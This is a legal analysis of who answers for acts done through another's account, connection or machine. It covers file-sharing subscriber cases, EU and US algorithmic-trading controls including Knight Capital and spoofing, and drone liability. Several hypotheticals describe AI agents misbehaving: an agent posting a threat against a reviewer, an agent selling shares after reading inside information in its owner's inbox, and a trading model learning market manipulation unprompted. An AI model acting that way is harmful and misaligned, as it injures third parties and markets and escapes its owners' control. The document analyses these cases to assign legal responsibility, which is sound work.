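Subscribers cannot satisfy the duty by pointing to a merely theoretical possibility that others in the household had access, as the BGH held in *Tauschbörse III* (2015). The husband in *Afterlife* did not have to log his wife's internet use or search her computer, because the constitution protects marriage and the family. But the court held that a subscriber may have to say whether their own computer contains file-sharing software.

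Two earlier rulings concern the separate question of whether subscribers are liable for failing to prevent what others do. In *Sommer unseres Lebens* (2010), a subscriber had left the manufacturer's password on his wireless network. The legal newsletter IRIS reports that the BGH treated a personal, sufficiently secure password as a minimum standard for private users even in 2006, when the infringement took place. The subscriber was at fault for his own lack of care, so there was no need to presume that he had shared anything. In *BearShare* (2014), a man's 20-year-old stepson had shared about 3,750 music files, and record companies demanded some €3,500 in costs from the stepfather. Raab (2014), in *Federal Supreme Court Clears Parents of Liability for Filesharing by Grown-Up Children*, explains that parents are not liable for their adult children's infringements unless they actually know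 of them.

A subscriber who knows who shared a file but refuses to say can be held liable. In *Loud* (2017), a couple told the court that they knew which of their children had shared a music album but would not name the child. They had to pay damages and legal costs. Germany's constitutional court explained in *Constitutional complaint regarding disclosure of family internet usage in filesharing cases* (2019) that the parents had been free to stay silent, but had to accept the risk that a court would then find the facts against them. The headline of DW's *Germany rules parents must betray children in piracy cases* (2017) therefore overstates the ruling. The constitutional court left open whether parents who do not know could be required to investigate.

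In *Bastei Lübbe* (2018), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) found the protection of families excessive. Someone had shared an audiobook through Michael Strotzer's internet connection. He said that his computer had been switched off and that his parents also had access to the connection, but that, as far as he knew, they had never heard of the book and did not use file-sharing software. The local court dismissed the claim. On appeal, the Munich court was inclined to hold him liable but thought that the BGH's case law prevented this, so it asked the CJEU whether such a rule was compatible with EU law.

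The CJEU held that EU law does not allow the owner of an internet connection to escape liability merely by naming a family member who might have had access, without details of when and how that person used it. Such a rule gave families "almost absolute protection" and left the rightholder unable to prove who was responsible. It would be acceptable only if the rightholder had another effective remedy, such as a claim against the owner in tort. The Advocate General, who advises the court, had taken a similar view. According to *CJEU Case C-149/17 / Opinion*, published by the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), he argued that a country that presumes the owner liable must apply that presumption consistently.

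The Bundesverfassungsgericht has since declared the BGH's case law fully compatible with the EU ruling. That is easy to accept for *Loud*, the case before it, in which the parents lost, but harder for *Afterlife*. The husband in *Afterlife* gave no details of when or how his wife used the internet, and the BGH said he did not need to. That is very close to the rule the CJEU rejected.

### The United States: being the subscriber is not enough

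American law gives the copyright holder less help at the start. The makers of the film *The Cobbler* traced downloads to a connection in Portland, Oregon, and sent 400 notices but got no reply, according to Project DISCO's *Cobbler Nevada v. Gonzales Provides Additional Clarity on Contributory Infringement* (2018). The subscriber was Thomas Gonzales, and the connection served an adult care home. Court documents quoted by the law firm Vondran Legal show that he declined to identify the residents, citing confidentiality. The film's makers concluded that he was probably not the infringer but then named him as the defendant.

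The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal of the case. According to Justia's *Cobbler Nevada, LLC v. Gonzalez* (2018), the court reasoned that several people and devices may share an IP address, so a claimant must allege "something more" than who the subscriber is to support even a reasonable inference that the subscriber infringed. The court also held that a subscriber who fails to police a connection is not liable for other people's infringements without intentionally encouraging or inducing them. Gonzales recovered his legal fees, while the German parents who withheld their child's name had to pay.

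Plaintiffs can still trace subscribers after the ruling. In a later case, also quoted by Vondran Legal, a defendant tried to use *Cobbler* to block a subpoena for his identity, and the judge refused. So being the subscriber may be enough to start an investigation even though it cannot support a claim.

### When the other user is an agent

In the earlier example, Ben's AI agent threatened a reviewer from the BrightLane account while he slept. If she sues him under section 114A, BrightLane may well count as his pseudonym, and giving the agent an account looks like helping it to publish. The other two triggers could apply to the wrong party. If the agent runs on a developer's servers, the registered subscriber and the custodian of the computer may be companies that know nothing about Ben's business.

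Courts know how to assess a claim that someone else was using the account. They can ask who had the password, whether that person was at home, and what the login records show. If Ben can show that an intruder took over the agent, he is making a version of this defence. But if he says that the agent made the threat unasked, he admits that no other person was using it. *Mkini* is probably the closest guide to that situation. On the majority's approach, he chose how the agent would run and should have had a way of catching threats, so being asleep would not help him. On the dissent's approach, he would become responsible once he knew of the message and left it up.

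The German duty to explain fits agents rather well, because Ben knows what he told the agent and the reviewer does not. The constitutional reasons for not making a subscriber examine his wife's computer do not apply to a program working for its owner. A court could reasonably expect Ben to disclose his instructions and check the agent's records, much as the BGH expects subscribers to say what software is on their own computers. But once he had done so, the burden would return to the reviewer. A film company in that position can at least consider suing the wife or the stepson, but the reviewer cannot sue the agent. The CJEU objected to a rule that left copyright holders with no effective remedy, and a court might be equally reluctant to let Ben's explanation end the case.

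*Cobbler* helps Ben less than it seems to, because Gonzales only left an internet connection open to people who made their own choices, whereas Ben put a program to work for his own business. A court would have to decide whether setting an agent to post counts as publishing what it posts before any evidence about that night could clear him.

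## Algorithmic trading: the firm answers for its algorithm

Under securities law, a firm that runs a trading program answers for the orders the program sends, whoever wrote the code and whether or not anyone expected them. Publication law leaves open the equivalent question of whether Ben answers for what his agent wrote. The main rules in the EU and the United States hold the firm responsible by imposing a non-transferable duty to keep the program under control, without presuming who was in control. A firm that says it lost control therefore comes close to admitting a breach. Presumptions and rebuttal matter only in cases that depend on what somebody knew or intended.

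### What counts as algorithmic trading

MiFID II, the EU's main securities-markets directive, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of orders with limited or no human intervention. These include whether and when to place an order, its price and quantity, and how to manage it afterwards. Software that only routes orders to an exchange, confirms them or processes completed trades is excluded.

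Trading can count as algorithmic under the EU definition, which requires "limited or no human intervention", even if a trader approves each order. The European Securities and Markets Authority, the EU's markets regulator, takes this position in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, published on 26 February 2026. If software works out the price and size of an order and a trader then clicks to approve it, the software has still determined the parameters. A program that only alerts a trader to an opportunity is outside the definition, provided no algorithm then executes the trade. A simple router is also outside it, but a "smart" router that also sets other features of the order, such as its size, is inside.

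Article 17 of MiFID II requires a firm that trades algorithmically to have effective systems and risk controls, so that its programs can cope with heavy trading, stay within set limits and do not send erroneous orders or otherwise disturb the market. The firm must test and monitor its programs, make sure that nobody can use them for market abuse, prepare for breakdowns, and tell its regulator and the exchange that it trades algorithmically. The regulator may then demand a description of the firm's strategies and limits. These duties apply if the firm is an investment firm, or an exchange member that the directive treats like one, and it trades algorithmically. A firm can dispute either condition, but Article 17 has no exception for a program that acted by itself.

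### Control as a legal duty

Under Article 4 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, which regulators usually call RTS 6, a firm that buys or outsources its trading software remains "fully responsible" for its obligations and must know enough about the software to meet them. Article 7 allows a firm to test its programs in an environment that a vendor or an exchange provides, but the firm remains responsible for the testing.

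A person designated by senior management must authorise a program before it goes live. Under Article 5, the firm's methods of developing and testing the program must ensure that it "does not behave in an unintended manner". Read literally, this makes an unexpected trade evidence against the firm, because methods that ensured this would have prevented the trade. The firm could reply that Article 5 regulates methods, that no test catches everything, and that the regulation allows for the nature, scale and complexity of each business. Even on that reading, the firm has to defend its testing, and it does not help that nobody expected the program to behave as it did.

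The regulation turns two of the four senses of control, limiting the means and being able to stop, into duties. Article 8 requires the firm to set limits before deployment on how many instruments the program trades, on the price, value and number of its orders, on the positions it builds up and on how many venues it uses. Article 12 requires a "kill functionality" that lets the firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. Article 15, which the UK's Financial Conduct Authority reproduces in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589 Chapter II Resilience of Trading Systems* (2017), adds automatic blocks on orders with outlying prices or sizes. It also requires a throttle that switches the system off after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

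In Washington, a car owner can escape liability by swearing that somebody else had control of the car. A trading firm that swore the same about its program would be admitting that it failed to set limits or use the kill function. Theft is also a weaker excuse for the firm, because Article 18 of the regulation requires it to protect its systems against intruders and test that protection every year.

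The UK has kept its own version of the regulation, RTS 6, since leaving the EU. The FCA's copy shows a small amendment to Article 9 in October 2025 and no replacement. In summer 2026 the FCA consulted on moving related standards, on share-price transparency and on exchanges' own systems, into its rulebook. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments* does not list RTS 6 among those standards, and the plans for wholesale markets in the FCA's *Regulatory Initiatives Grid* (2026) do not include a replacement.

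### Records that lead back to a person

Trading firms must keep the kind of records whose absence made the German subscribers and Malaysian bloggers of earlier cases hard to identify. Article 5 of the European Commission's regulation requires firms to log every material change to their trading software, recording what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it. Under Article 12, they must also be able to identify the algorithm, and the trader, trading desk or client, responsible for each order they have sent.

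Suppose a program buys 50,000 shares at an absurd price. The tracing rule lets a regulator identify the algorithm and the desk that runs it. The change log may show that an engineer altered the pricing module the evening before and that a manager approved the change. The regulator can hold the firm responsible without this information, but needs it to decide whether the firm's controls were poor and whether anybody meant the trade to happen.

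When EU firms report their trades to a regulator, they must also identify the person or algorithm within the firm responsible for the investment decision, and the person or algorithm responsible for executing it. Delegated Regulation 2017/590 requires the firm to give each algorithm its own code and to use that code consistently. If a human and an algorithm both took part in the execution, the firm decides which was primarily responsible, using criteria it set in advance. An official form can therefore name software as "responsible" for a decision, which helps investigators sort trades but moves no legal responsibility away from the firm. The UK will cut its own transaction reports from 65 fields to 52 from 3 April 2028, according to HSF Kramer's *Daily FSR Update* (2026).

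### Bought algorithms and chains of firms

A trade may involve a software vendor, a firm that generates the order, a broker that executes it and a client who initiated the trade. Any of them might say that another had control. ESMA's briefing covers the main arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who answers for compliance with RTS 6 |
|---|---|
| A firm uses an algorithm that it has bought or outsourced | The firm, "fully and solely" |
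| One firm's algorithm generates orders and another firm executes them | The executing firm, which ESMA deems to be trading algorithmically; both firms, if both trade algorithmically |
| Only one of the parties is an investment firm under MiFID II | That firm, for example where the algorithm comes from a company outside the EU |
| A client that is an authorised firm trades through a broker's direct electronic access | The client directly, and the broker for ensuring that the client complies |
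| A client that is not an authorised firm trades in the same way | The broker alone |

The second row contains a deeming rule. The executing firm cannot escape it by proving that it had no say in the price or timing. It can argue only that it did not execute the order or that no algorithm set the order's parameters. The other rows describe non-transferable duties. Contracts may divide up the work of testing, monitoring and record-keeping, but in ESMA's view the firm remains accountable to the regulator.

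ESMA's briefing is not binding, as stated in its introduction, so a firm could still contest the deeming rule in court. The rest has a firmer legal basis, because the words "fully responsible" are in Article 4 of the regulation, and Article 17(5) of MiFID II makes brokers that offer direct electronic access responsible for ensuring that their clients comply.

Under direct electronic access, a client sends orders to the exchange under the broker's trading code. Under recital 13 of the regulation, the broker should remain responsible for trading under its code, and should know enough about its clients' intentions, capabilities, finances and trustworthiness. The broker is responsible because it lent the code, and the law does not infer from the code who was trading. The broker must run its own checks on each client's orders before they reach the market, even if the client has checks too, and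 only the broker may set or change its checks.

ESMA also wants firms to keep practical control over outsourced programs, including the ability to suspend or terminate trading without the vendor's consent. Practice sometimes falls short of this. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. Those using third-party algorithms relied on the vendor's simulation tests, and some lacked a good technical understanding of how the algorithms were developed. Some firms' inventories of algorithms did not list who was allowed to operate them. The sample is small, and most of the firms understood their obligations well, but the review suggests that a firm can be fully responsible in law for a program it understands poorly.

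### Programs that keep learning

Unlike a bought algorithm, which stays the same from one day to the next, a machine-learning model may change as the firm retrains it on new data. This makes it harder to apply a regulation that requires new tests whenever a program changes substantially. ESMA counts any modification as material if it may alter the program's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. It lists retraining a machine-learning component among the changes after which a firm should consider retesting. It also warns that many small recalibrations may add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

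MiFID II and RTS 6 don't mention AI, so ESMA applies their existing articles to it. It says firms should take account of AI in the annual self-assessment that every algorithmic trading firm must carry out. Compliance staff must also have at least a general understanding of how the firm's programs work, and ESMA concludes from this that trading algorithms should be explainable and that the firm must be able to explain how AI affects the algorithms' decisions. This conclusion goes well beyond a rule about what compliance staff know. But it matters for the autonomy defence, because a firm that tells its regulator nobody can explain why the model did something may be admitting to a second failing. The EU's AI Act does not currently list algorithmic trading as a high-risk use, but the list is reviewed annually.

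At least one national regulator has adopted this approach. The Dutch markets authority (AFM), in *Expectations for the use of algorithmic trading further clarified* (2026), told firms to ensure that their algorithms are explainable and auditable, "do not act unintentionally" and have clear lines of accountability. It said it would ask a number of firms and banks for their validation reports in the third quarter of 2026.

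### Knight Capital

The American rule sets a looser standard than Article 5, but its first use shows that a firm gains little by claiming surprise. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in 2010. It requires brokers with market access to establish, document and maintain controls and supervisory procedures "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of that access, according to Mondaq. The controls must deal with erroneous and duplicate orders, and with orders that exceed preset credit and capital limits. Like the EU broker's checks, they must be under the broker's direct and exclusive control.

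Knight Capital, a large American broker, had a router called SMARS that took a customer's "parent" order and sent "child" orders to the market until the parent order was complete. An old part of the code had once used a counter to determine when to stop. Feldman's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains that Knight had moved the counter and never retested the old code. When Knight installed new code in the summer of 2012, a technician failed to copy it to one of the servers, and no colleague checked.

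On the morning of 1 August, that server ran the old code, which kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*, while processing 212 small retail orders, Knight's router sent millions of orders over 45 minutes and obtained more than 4 million executions in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. That is an average of nearly 19,000 executions per customer order. The SEC also describes how staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the servers where it was working properly, which caused the old code to run on those as well.

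When the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion more than it had sold in 80 stocks and sold about $3.15 billion more than it had bought in the other 74. Courthouse News, which quotes these figures from the order, puts the loss at over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. The SEC (2013) announced the case as its first under the rule, and Knight paid another $12 million to settle the charges.

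The SEC's case was that Knight lacked controls that would have caught the problem, such as one comparing the orders leaving the router with the orders entering it. The SEC did not need to dispute that nobody wanted the trades, that no customer had asked for them or that the code responsible was obsolete. According to Advisor.ca, the SEC also found that an internal system had sent staff 97 automated emails before the market opened that mentioned the router and identified an error. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The rule covers automated systems and, in the words of the order, "the possibility of these types of errors". A broker must therefore prepare for errors that nobody foresaw, and the runaway orders were the best evidence that Knight had not done so.

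An accident does not by itself prove a breach. Under the "reasonably designed" standard, a broker whose sensible controls failed in a way nobody could have anticipated might win. Knight settled, so no judge tested how much room the standard leaves. The evidence in such a case would concern test reports, limits and response plans. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* drew the lesson from the order that brokers should have controls that halt a system when the system itself behaves abnormally. If Ben owed a similar duty, the question about his agent's threat would be whether he had installed a filter, and his being asleep would count against him.

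### Presumed use of inside information

Rules about systems and controls can apply regardless of anyone's state of mind. That is harder with insider dealing, because the wrong lies in using information that other investors lack. In *Spector Photo Group* (2009), the EU's Court of Justice had to decide what a regulator must prove about that use.

Spector, a listed Belgian company, bought its own shares in August 2003 to supply an option scheme for its employees. It later published news about its results and business, and the share price rose. The Belgian regulator fined the company €80,000 and one of its executives, Chris Van Raemdonck, €20,000, for trading while they held inside information. They argued that holding information is different from using it.

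The Court held that if a person who holds inside information trades in the shares concerned, this implies that the person used the information, but the person must be free to rebut that. This is a rebuttable presumption in the strict sense, and the Court relied on *Salabiaku* for the limits on such presumptions. It also held that whether someone has broken the rule depends on the rule's purpose, which is to put investors on an equal footing. For instance, a trader who merely carries out a client's order may hold inside information without misusing it.

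The Court presumed so much because it reasoned that a trade normally results from a series of decisions, so the person who makes it can hardly be unaware of what they are doing. That is true of a company treasurer who places an order by telephone, but much less so of a firm whose agent decides on 300 trades in a morning. The firm's legal department may hold inside information while the agent, which has never had access to that department's files, buys the shares because of a pattern in their price.

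Article 9 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation of 2014 now protects that firm if it had effective internal barriers between the inside information and the natural persons who made or influenced the decision to trade, and did not encourage them to trade. The drafters had human traders in mind, but if an agent takes the decision, there may be no natural person to keep behind the barrier, and a literal reader could conclude that the agent may look at anything. That reading would defeat the purpose on which *Spector* relied. A regulator could also use another paragraph of Article 9, which allows it to find a breach if it establishes an illegitimate reason for the trade. The sensible course for the firm is to keep the agent behind the same barrier as a human trader and to record what the agent reads.

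### A program fixed in advance

American law went through a similar debate. In *SEC v. Adler* (1998), a federal appeals court held that trading while in possession of inside information raises a strong inference that the insider used it, which the insider may rebut. In 2000 the SEC adopted a stricter rule, Rule 10b5-1, under which a person trades "on the basis of" inside information if the person was aware of it when trading. Insiders can no longer avoid liability just by proving that they would have sold the shares anyway. They must instead prove one of the defences listed in the rule.

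The main defence protects trades that the insider arranged before learning the information, through a binding contract, an instruction to somebody else or a written plan. The arrangement must also meet one of three conditions:

1. It states the amount, price and date of the trades.
2. It includes a written formula, algorithm or computer program that determines them.
3. It leaves the insider no later influence over how, when or whether to trade, and anyone else who does have that influence is unaware of the information when using it.

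The trade must then follow the arrangement without alteration, and the insider must have acted in good faith. Since the SEC tightened the rule in 2022, directors and officers have also had to wait at least 90 days between adopting a plan and the first trade. Changing the amount, price or timing of the trades counts as ending the old plan and adopting a new one, and the SEC expressly included changes to a computer program that affect any of these.

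Lack of control over the trades excuses the insider here, although it was Knight's offence, because the two rules guard against different harms. The market access rule protects the market from bad orders, so somebody has to be able to stop them. Rule 10b5-1 protects other investors from an insider who uses secret knowledge to steer trades, and a program the insider can no longer steer does not pose that risk, even if it trades badly.

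### Could a learning agent meet the test?

Suppose Ann is the finance director of a listed company. In January, when she has no inside information, she adopts a written plan under which an AI agent will sell 10,000 of her shares during the year and choose the days and prices itself. In June she learns that the company has lost its largest customer. In July, a week before the company announces the loss, the agent sells 4,000 shares. Ann was aware of the loss when the agent sold the shares, so she needs the defence.

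If the agent's model stayed frozen from January and the agent used only public market data, she has a good case. The second condition requires only a computer program that determines the amount, price and date, and the agent is one. It meets the condition even though nobody could have predicted the July sale or can fully explain it. Even a simpler program that sells whenever the price passes $40 sells on dates that nobody knows in advance.

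If an agent goes on learning, each update may count as a "modification" of the program. Ann would then adopt a new plan every time the model adjusted itself, including one in June, when she knew the bad news, and the defence would fail. Her lawyers could argue that the learning procedure was part of the program from the beginning, just as a formula using a moving average remains the same formula when its numbers change every day. That seems the better reading where the updates follow automatically from market data. The argument is much weaker if somebody decides to retrain the model, or if the agent runs on a developer's model that the developer replaces in May with a newer version. The program that sold the shares is then not the one that Ann adopted, even though she had nothing to do with the change. ESMA's treatment of retraining as a change that may call for new tests supports this view,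 though it serves a different purpose.

The more serious danger is that the agent may read inside information. AI agents are useful largely because people connect them to their email, calendars and documents. If Ann's agent can see her inbox, it may find the June message about the lost customer and sell because of it, without any instruction from her. The third condition would exclude a human broker who knew the news, but it applies only to a "person", which an agent is not. The second condition does not specify what a program may take into account. Ann could therefore argue that the rule, read literally, protects her. She would probably lose, because setting up a plan that can use her confidential messages is hard to reconcile with good faith, and every message she left where the agent could read it might count as a way of influencing the plan.

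To meet her burden of proof, Ann would need a copy of the model as it stood in January, evidence that nobody changed it, and a record of everything the agent received. A broker's client would need far less evidence, because the broker can testify.

Companies have a separate defence under the same rule if they can show that the individual who made the investment decision was unaware of the information and that the company had reasonable policies to prevent insider trading. If a software agent made the decision, the company may have no such individual to put forward, which is also a difficulty under the EU's Article 9.

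### Intent proved through the programmer

*Spoofing* is placing an order with the intent to cancel it before anyone can trade with it, usually to create a false impression of supply or demand. In a criminal spoofing case, prosecutors must prove that intent without the help regulators get from the rules on inside information, which either presume that a trader used the information or require only that the trader was aware of it. In *United States v. Coscia* (2017), the first such case to reach a federal appeals court, prosecutors proved intent using the defendant's own software.

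In 2011 Michael Coscia, a commodity futures trader, had a programmer, Jeremiah Park, write two programs that placed a small order on one side of the market and large orders on the other. When he wanted to buy, the large sell orders pushed the price down towards his small buy order. The programs cancelled the large orders after a fraction of a second, as soon as anyone began to fill them, or once the small order had gone through. Then they reversed the process to sell at a higher price. Coscia made $1.4 million in about ten weeks.

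Coscia argued on appeal that his orders were real, that anyone could have traded with them while they stood, and that traders cancel orders all the time. The court of appeals upheld his conviction. The judges reasoned that ordinary traders who cancel an order had wanted it filled unless something changed, whereas Coscia never wanted his large orders filled. Park had testified that the programs were designed to avoid having the large orders filled, and that those orders were meant to pump the market. Trading records from the Chicago Mercantile Exchange supported his testimony, showing that other traders filled about 36% of Coscia's small orders and 0.08% of his large ones.

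Automation made Coscia easier to convict because a program's conditions for cancelling an order are in its code, and a programmer can say who asked for them. A human trader's reasons for cancelling an order are mostly guesswork. Coscia's software did exactly what he wanted, so its behaviour was good evidence of his intent.

A learning system breaks that connection. In 2023 the Dutch regulator warned that machine-learning models may inadvertently learn to manipulate markets, according to RegAlert's *AFM Market Watch 8* (2023). Suppose a firm trains a model to earn as much as possible, and the model finds that placing large orders and soon cancelling them moves the price in its favor. The fill rates might look like Coscia's, but no witness like Park could testify that anyone had asked for a decoy. An American prosecutor would have to look for intent in what happened after training, such as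 a manager's decision to leave the model running after a surveillance report showed the pattern.

The EU's civil rules against manipulation apply whether or not that manager is found. Article 12 of the Market Abuse Regulation covers orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, and it expressly mentions algorithmic strategies. A firm has a defence if it establishes that it had legitimate reasons and followed a market practice that the regulator accepts. Proof that the model learned the manipulative strategy on its own would satisfy neither condition. RTS 6 also requires the firm to run automated surveillance of its own trading for signs of manipulation, so the firm would have to explain why the surveillance missed the pattern or why nobody acted on the alert.

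## Drones: registered owners, operators and remote pilots

The rules on trading programs make a firm responsible from the start and leave it little to rebut. An older rule in aviation law is a rebuttable presumption of control in the strict sense. Under the Rome Convention of 1952, a treaty on damage that foreign aircraft cause on the ground, a court presumes that the registered owner was using the aircraft unless the owner proves that somebody else was. The treaty's drafters had crewed aircraft in mind. Most drone rules instead give separate duties to the person or company behind a flight and to whoever can steer the drone.

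### The presumption in the Rome Convention

Under the *Convention on Damage Caused by Foreign Aircraft to Third Parties* (1952), a person who suffers damage on the ground has to prove only that an aircraft in flight, or something that fell from it, caused the damage. The *operator* must pay even if the pilot was not careless. Article 2 defines the operator as whoever "was making use of the aircraft" at the time. An owner who lets others use an aircraft but keeps control of its navigation remains the operator. A company also counts as using an aircraft when its staff fly it as part of their work, even if they exceed their authority.

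Suppose Ben now delivers his bicycle lights by drone. He has told an employee to keep to the main road, but the employee takes a short cut and the drone falls through Carla's greenhouse. If the Convention applied, Ben would be the operator even though the employee disobeyed him. If he had hired the drone from a fleet company that kept control of its navigation, the company would be the operator. If flight software had chosen the short cut by itself, the autonomy defence would not help Ben, because he would still have been using the drone, and liability depends on use rather than steering.

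Carla may know none of this. She has the wreckage and perhaps a registration mark, so the Convention lets her start with the registered owner. To avoid liability, the owner must prove that someone else was the operator and, as far as the court's procedure allows, take steps to bring that person into the case. In Washington, by comparison, a car owner need only swear that someone else had the car. The Convention's stricter rule avoids the result that troubled the EU's Court of Justice in *Bastei Lübbe*, where a subscriber could point to a relative and leave the claimant with nobody to sue.

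An owner who rebuts the presumption may still have to pay. Under Article 3, the lender shares liability with the borrower unless the borrower had the exclusive right to use the aircraft for more than fourteen days. Under Article 4, if someone uses the aircraft without consent, the person entitled to control its navigation is liable together with the unlawful user, unless that person proves "due care to prevent such use". In Washington, a car owner is excused by showing that the car was stolen, but the owner of a stolen aircraft would also have to show precautions such as locking the hangar.

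Whether staff acted within their authority also affects how much the operator owes. The Convention caps compensation according to the aircraft's weight. In the original text, the cap for an aircraft of up to 1,000 kg is 500,000 gold francs, which is about 29 kg of pure gold. A thief's liability has no cap. The operator's cap disappears if the claimant proves that the operator or its staff meant to cause damage, but for staff the claimant must also prove that they were acting within their authority. So if an employee crashes a drone on purpose and against orders, the employer pays only up to the cap.

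The *Convention on Damage Caused by Foreign Aircraft to Third Parties* covers few accidents. A 2022 copy of its list of parties shows 51 states, including Brazil, Italy, Russia and Spain. Britain and France signed but did not ratify, the United States and Germany are not on the list, and Canada, Australia and Nigeria have withdrawn. The Convention applies only when an aircraft registered in one member state causes damage in another, and it excludes military, customs and police aircraft. Italy also applies it to domestic flights, according to a note in an Italian edition, *Convenzione sui danni causati da aeromobili stranieri a terzi sulla superficie* (1952).

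The text doesn't require a pilot on board, so a court could apply it to drones. But the presumption requires a registered owner, and many small drones have none because European registers usually record the operator rather than the drone. For those drones, Carla would have to prove who the operator was.

### Strict liability in Britain and Germany

Britain and Germany each impose strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, for damage that aircraft cause on the ground. Their rules differ from the Convention and from each other on who is liable when someone other than the owner is using the aircraft.

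| | Rome Convention | Section 76, UK | Section 33, Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays without proof of fault | The operator, presumed to be the registered owner | The owner | The keeper (*Halter*), who runs the aircraft on their own account |
| Aircraft lent or hired out | The lender shares liability unless the user had exclusive use for more than 14 days | The hirer replaces the owner if the hire exceeds 14 days and the owner employs none of the crew | The keeper pays if they entrusted the aircraft to the user |
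| Use without consent | Both are liable, unless the person entitled to control navigation proves due care | No special rule | The user replaces the keeper, but the keeper is also liable if their fault made the use possible |
| Drones | Not mentioned | Covered, in the Law Commission's view | Covered, since German law counts drones as aircraft |

Under the UK's *Civil Aviation Act 1982, Section 76*, Carla can recover damages "as if" the owner's wilful act, neglect or default had caused the loss, unless her own negligence contributed to it. The section deems the owner at fault without any finding about what the owner did, just as a British rule treats an owner who ignores a penalty notice as the driver. The owner can dispute ownership, show that the drone was on a long hire or argue that the victim was negligent, but proving that the drone acted unexpectedly is no defence.

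Section 76 does not mention theft. Read literally, it makes the owner of a stolen drone pay Carla. A separate subsection entitles the owner to an indemnity from anyone else who is legally liable, including the thief, but that right is worth little if nobody finds the thief. A judge might resist such a harsh result, but the wording gives the owner little to rely on.

German law is more lenient than the Convention towards a keeper whose aircraft someone takes. Under section 33 of the Aviation Act (*Luftverkehrsgesetz*), a person who uses an aircraft without the keeper's knowledge and consent becomes liable in the keeper's place. The keeper stays liable as well only if their fault made the use possible, and Carla would ordinarily have to prove that fault. This exception does not apply if the keeper employed the user to fly the aircraft. Under the Convention, the person entitled to control the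 aircraft must prove due care. The difference matters most for drones, because the owner knows how they stored the controller and protected the software, and the victim does not.

In *Aviation Autonomy* (2026), the Law Commission, which advises the government on reforming the law of England and Wales, considered whether section 76 still works without a pilot on board. It concluded that the existing strict liability rules will continue to work effectively for drones. It expects more lawsuits against manufacturers and designers as automation grows, and has left product liability to a separate project that began in 2025.

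### Operators and pilots in European drone rules

Strict liability decides who compensates a victim, while the EU's main drone regulation, 2019/947, divides responsibility for keeping a flight safe between the operator and the remote pilot. The *operator* is any person or company that operates or intends to operate one or more drones. The *remote pilot* is the person who flies the drone or, if it flies automatically, monitors its course and can intervene. Britain has kept its own version of the regulation since leaving the EU.

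Operators must register and display their registration number on every drone. The requirement applies to drones of 250 grams or more, lighter drones that carry a camera and are not toys, and any flight that needs prior authorisation. Only drones that require full certification are themselves registered as aircraft. The number on a small drone therefore identifies the operator, who is responsible for its flights, but not the pilot.

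The British offences treat operators and pilots separately. Under *The Air Navigation (Amendment) Order 2020*, an operator must not "cause or permit" a flight that breaks the rules, and a pilot must reasonably believe at take-off that a planned low-risk flight will comply with them. The Order's offences contain no presumption that the registered operator was flying. Such a presumption would often be false, because the Order set the minimum age at 12 for pilots of low-risk flights and 18 for registered operators, so a drone flown by a child may carry a parent's registration number.

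Conventional aviation has a harsher rule. When a flight breaks the rules of *The Air Navigation Order 2016*, Article 265 deems both the aircraft's operator and its pilot in command to have broken them. Either can escape by proving that the breach happened without their "consent or connivance" and that they exercised all due diligence to prevent it. Despite the word "deemed", this is closer to a rebuttable presumption that shifts the burden of persuasion. An operator who proves that the pilot disobeyed orders must still show proper training and supervision. A further paragraph excuses anyone who proves that they could not have avoided the cause of the breach by reasonable care.

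It is less clear whether this rule applies to ordinary drones. The 2020 Order expressly applies the reasonable-care excuse to the new drone offences, but not the rule that deems the operator to have broken the law. That suggests the prosecution must prove what a drone operator did. The Law Commission found that Article 265 is unnecessarily complicated, is unclear about its defences and tends to produce results that are hard to justify. It recommended reforming the article, which courts have had little chance to clarify because prosecutions are rare.

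### When there is no pilot

Under Regulation 2019/947, an operation is *autonomous* only if the remote pilot cannot intervene. A drone that plans its own route, avoids birds and lands by itself is still remotely piloted if a person watching a screen can change its course. Of the four senses of control, this definition uses the ability to stop, regardless of who chose the route or whether the person ever touched the controls.

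The Law Commission recommended keeping this definition because it draws a clear line and keeps a human responsible for a wide range of automated flights. When nobody can intervene, responsibility shifts towards the operator. The Commission does not expect autonomous flight in the medium term, and British law currently allows it only with the regulator's approval.

For authorised autonomous flights, the current rules require the operator to allocate the tasks that a pilot would have performed, such as avoiding collisions and keeping out of restricted areas. The Law Commission thought this hard to apply, because an employee cannot avoid a collision if nobody can steer the drone. It recommended requiring the operator to use a drone that can perform those tasks itself, including breaking off a flight that puts people or property at risk.

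This would change what the operator has to prove. Under the current wording, a company might defend itself by producing a chart that assigns collision avoidance to its safety manager. Under the proposed wording, it would have to show that its drone was capable of avoiding collisions, so an unexplained collision would count against it much as the runaway orders did against Knight Capital. The operator would have a non-transferable duty to carry out checks before take-off, so it would remain responsible for them even if ground staff or software did the work. The Law Commission also wants to make flight data recorders compulsory on autonomous drones. It presents them as a way to help investigate accidents, but the same data could show whether the operator's drone met the requirements.

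### The American rules

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) avoids most arguments about who operated a drone by defining "operate" broadly. To operate an aircraft is to use it, cause it to be used or authorise its use for air navigation, "with or without the right of legal control". If a company orders a flight and an employee flies the drone, both are operating it. The FAA therefore needs no presumption to act against an owner, but it must prove that the owner caused or authorised the flight. An owner who knew nothing of the flight falls outside the definition.

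Part 107 of the FAA's regulations, which covers most commercial flights by drones under 55 pounds, requires one person to be the *remote pilot in command*, who is directly responsible for the flight and has the final say over it. Even if a colleague holds the controls or software does the flying, the pilot in command remains responsible and must be able to direct the drone so that it complies with the rules.

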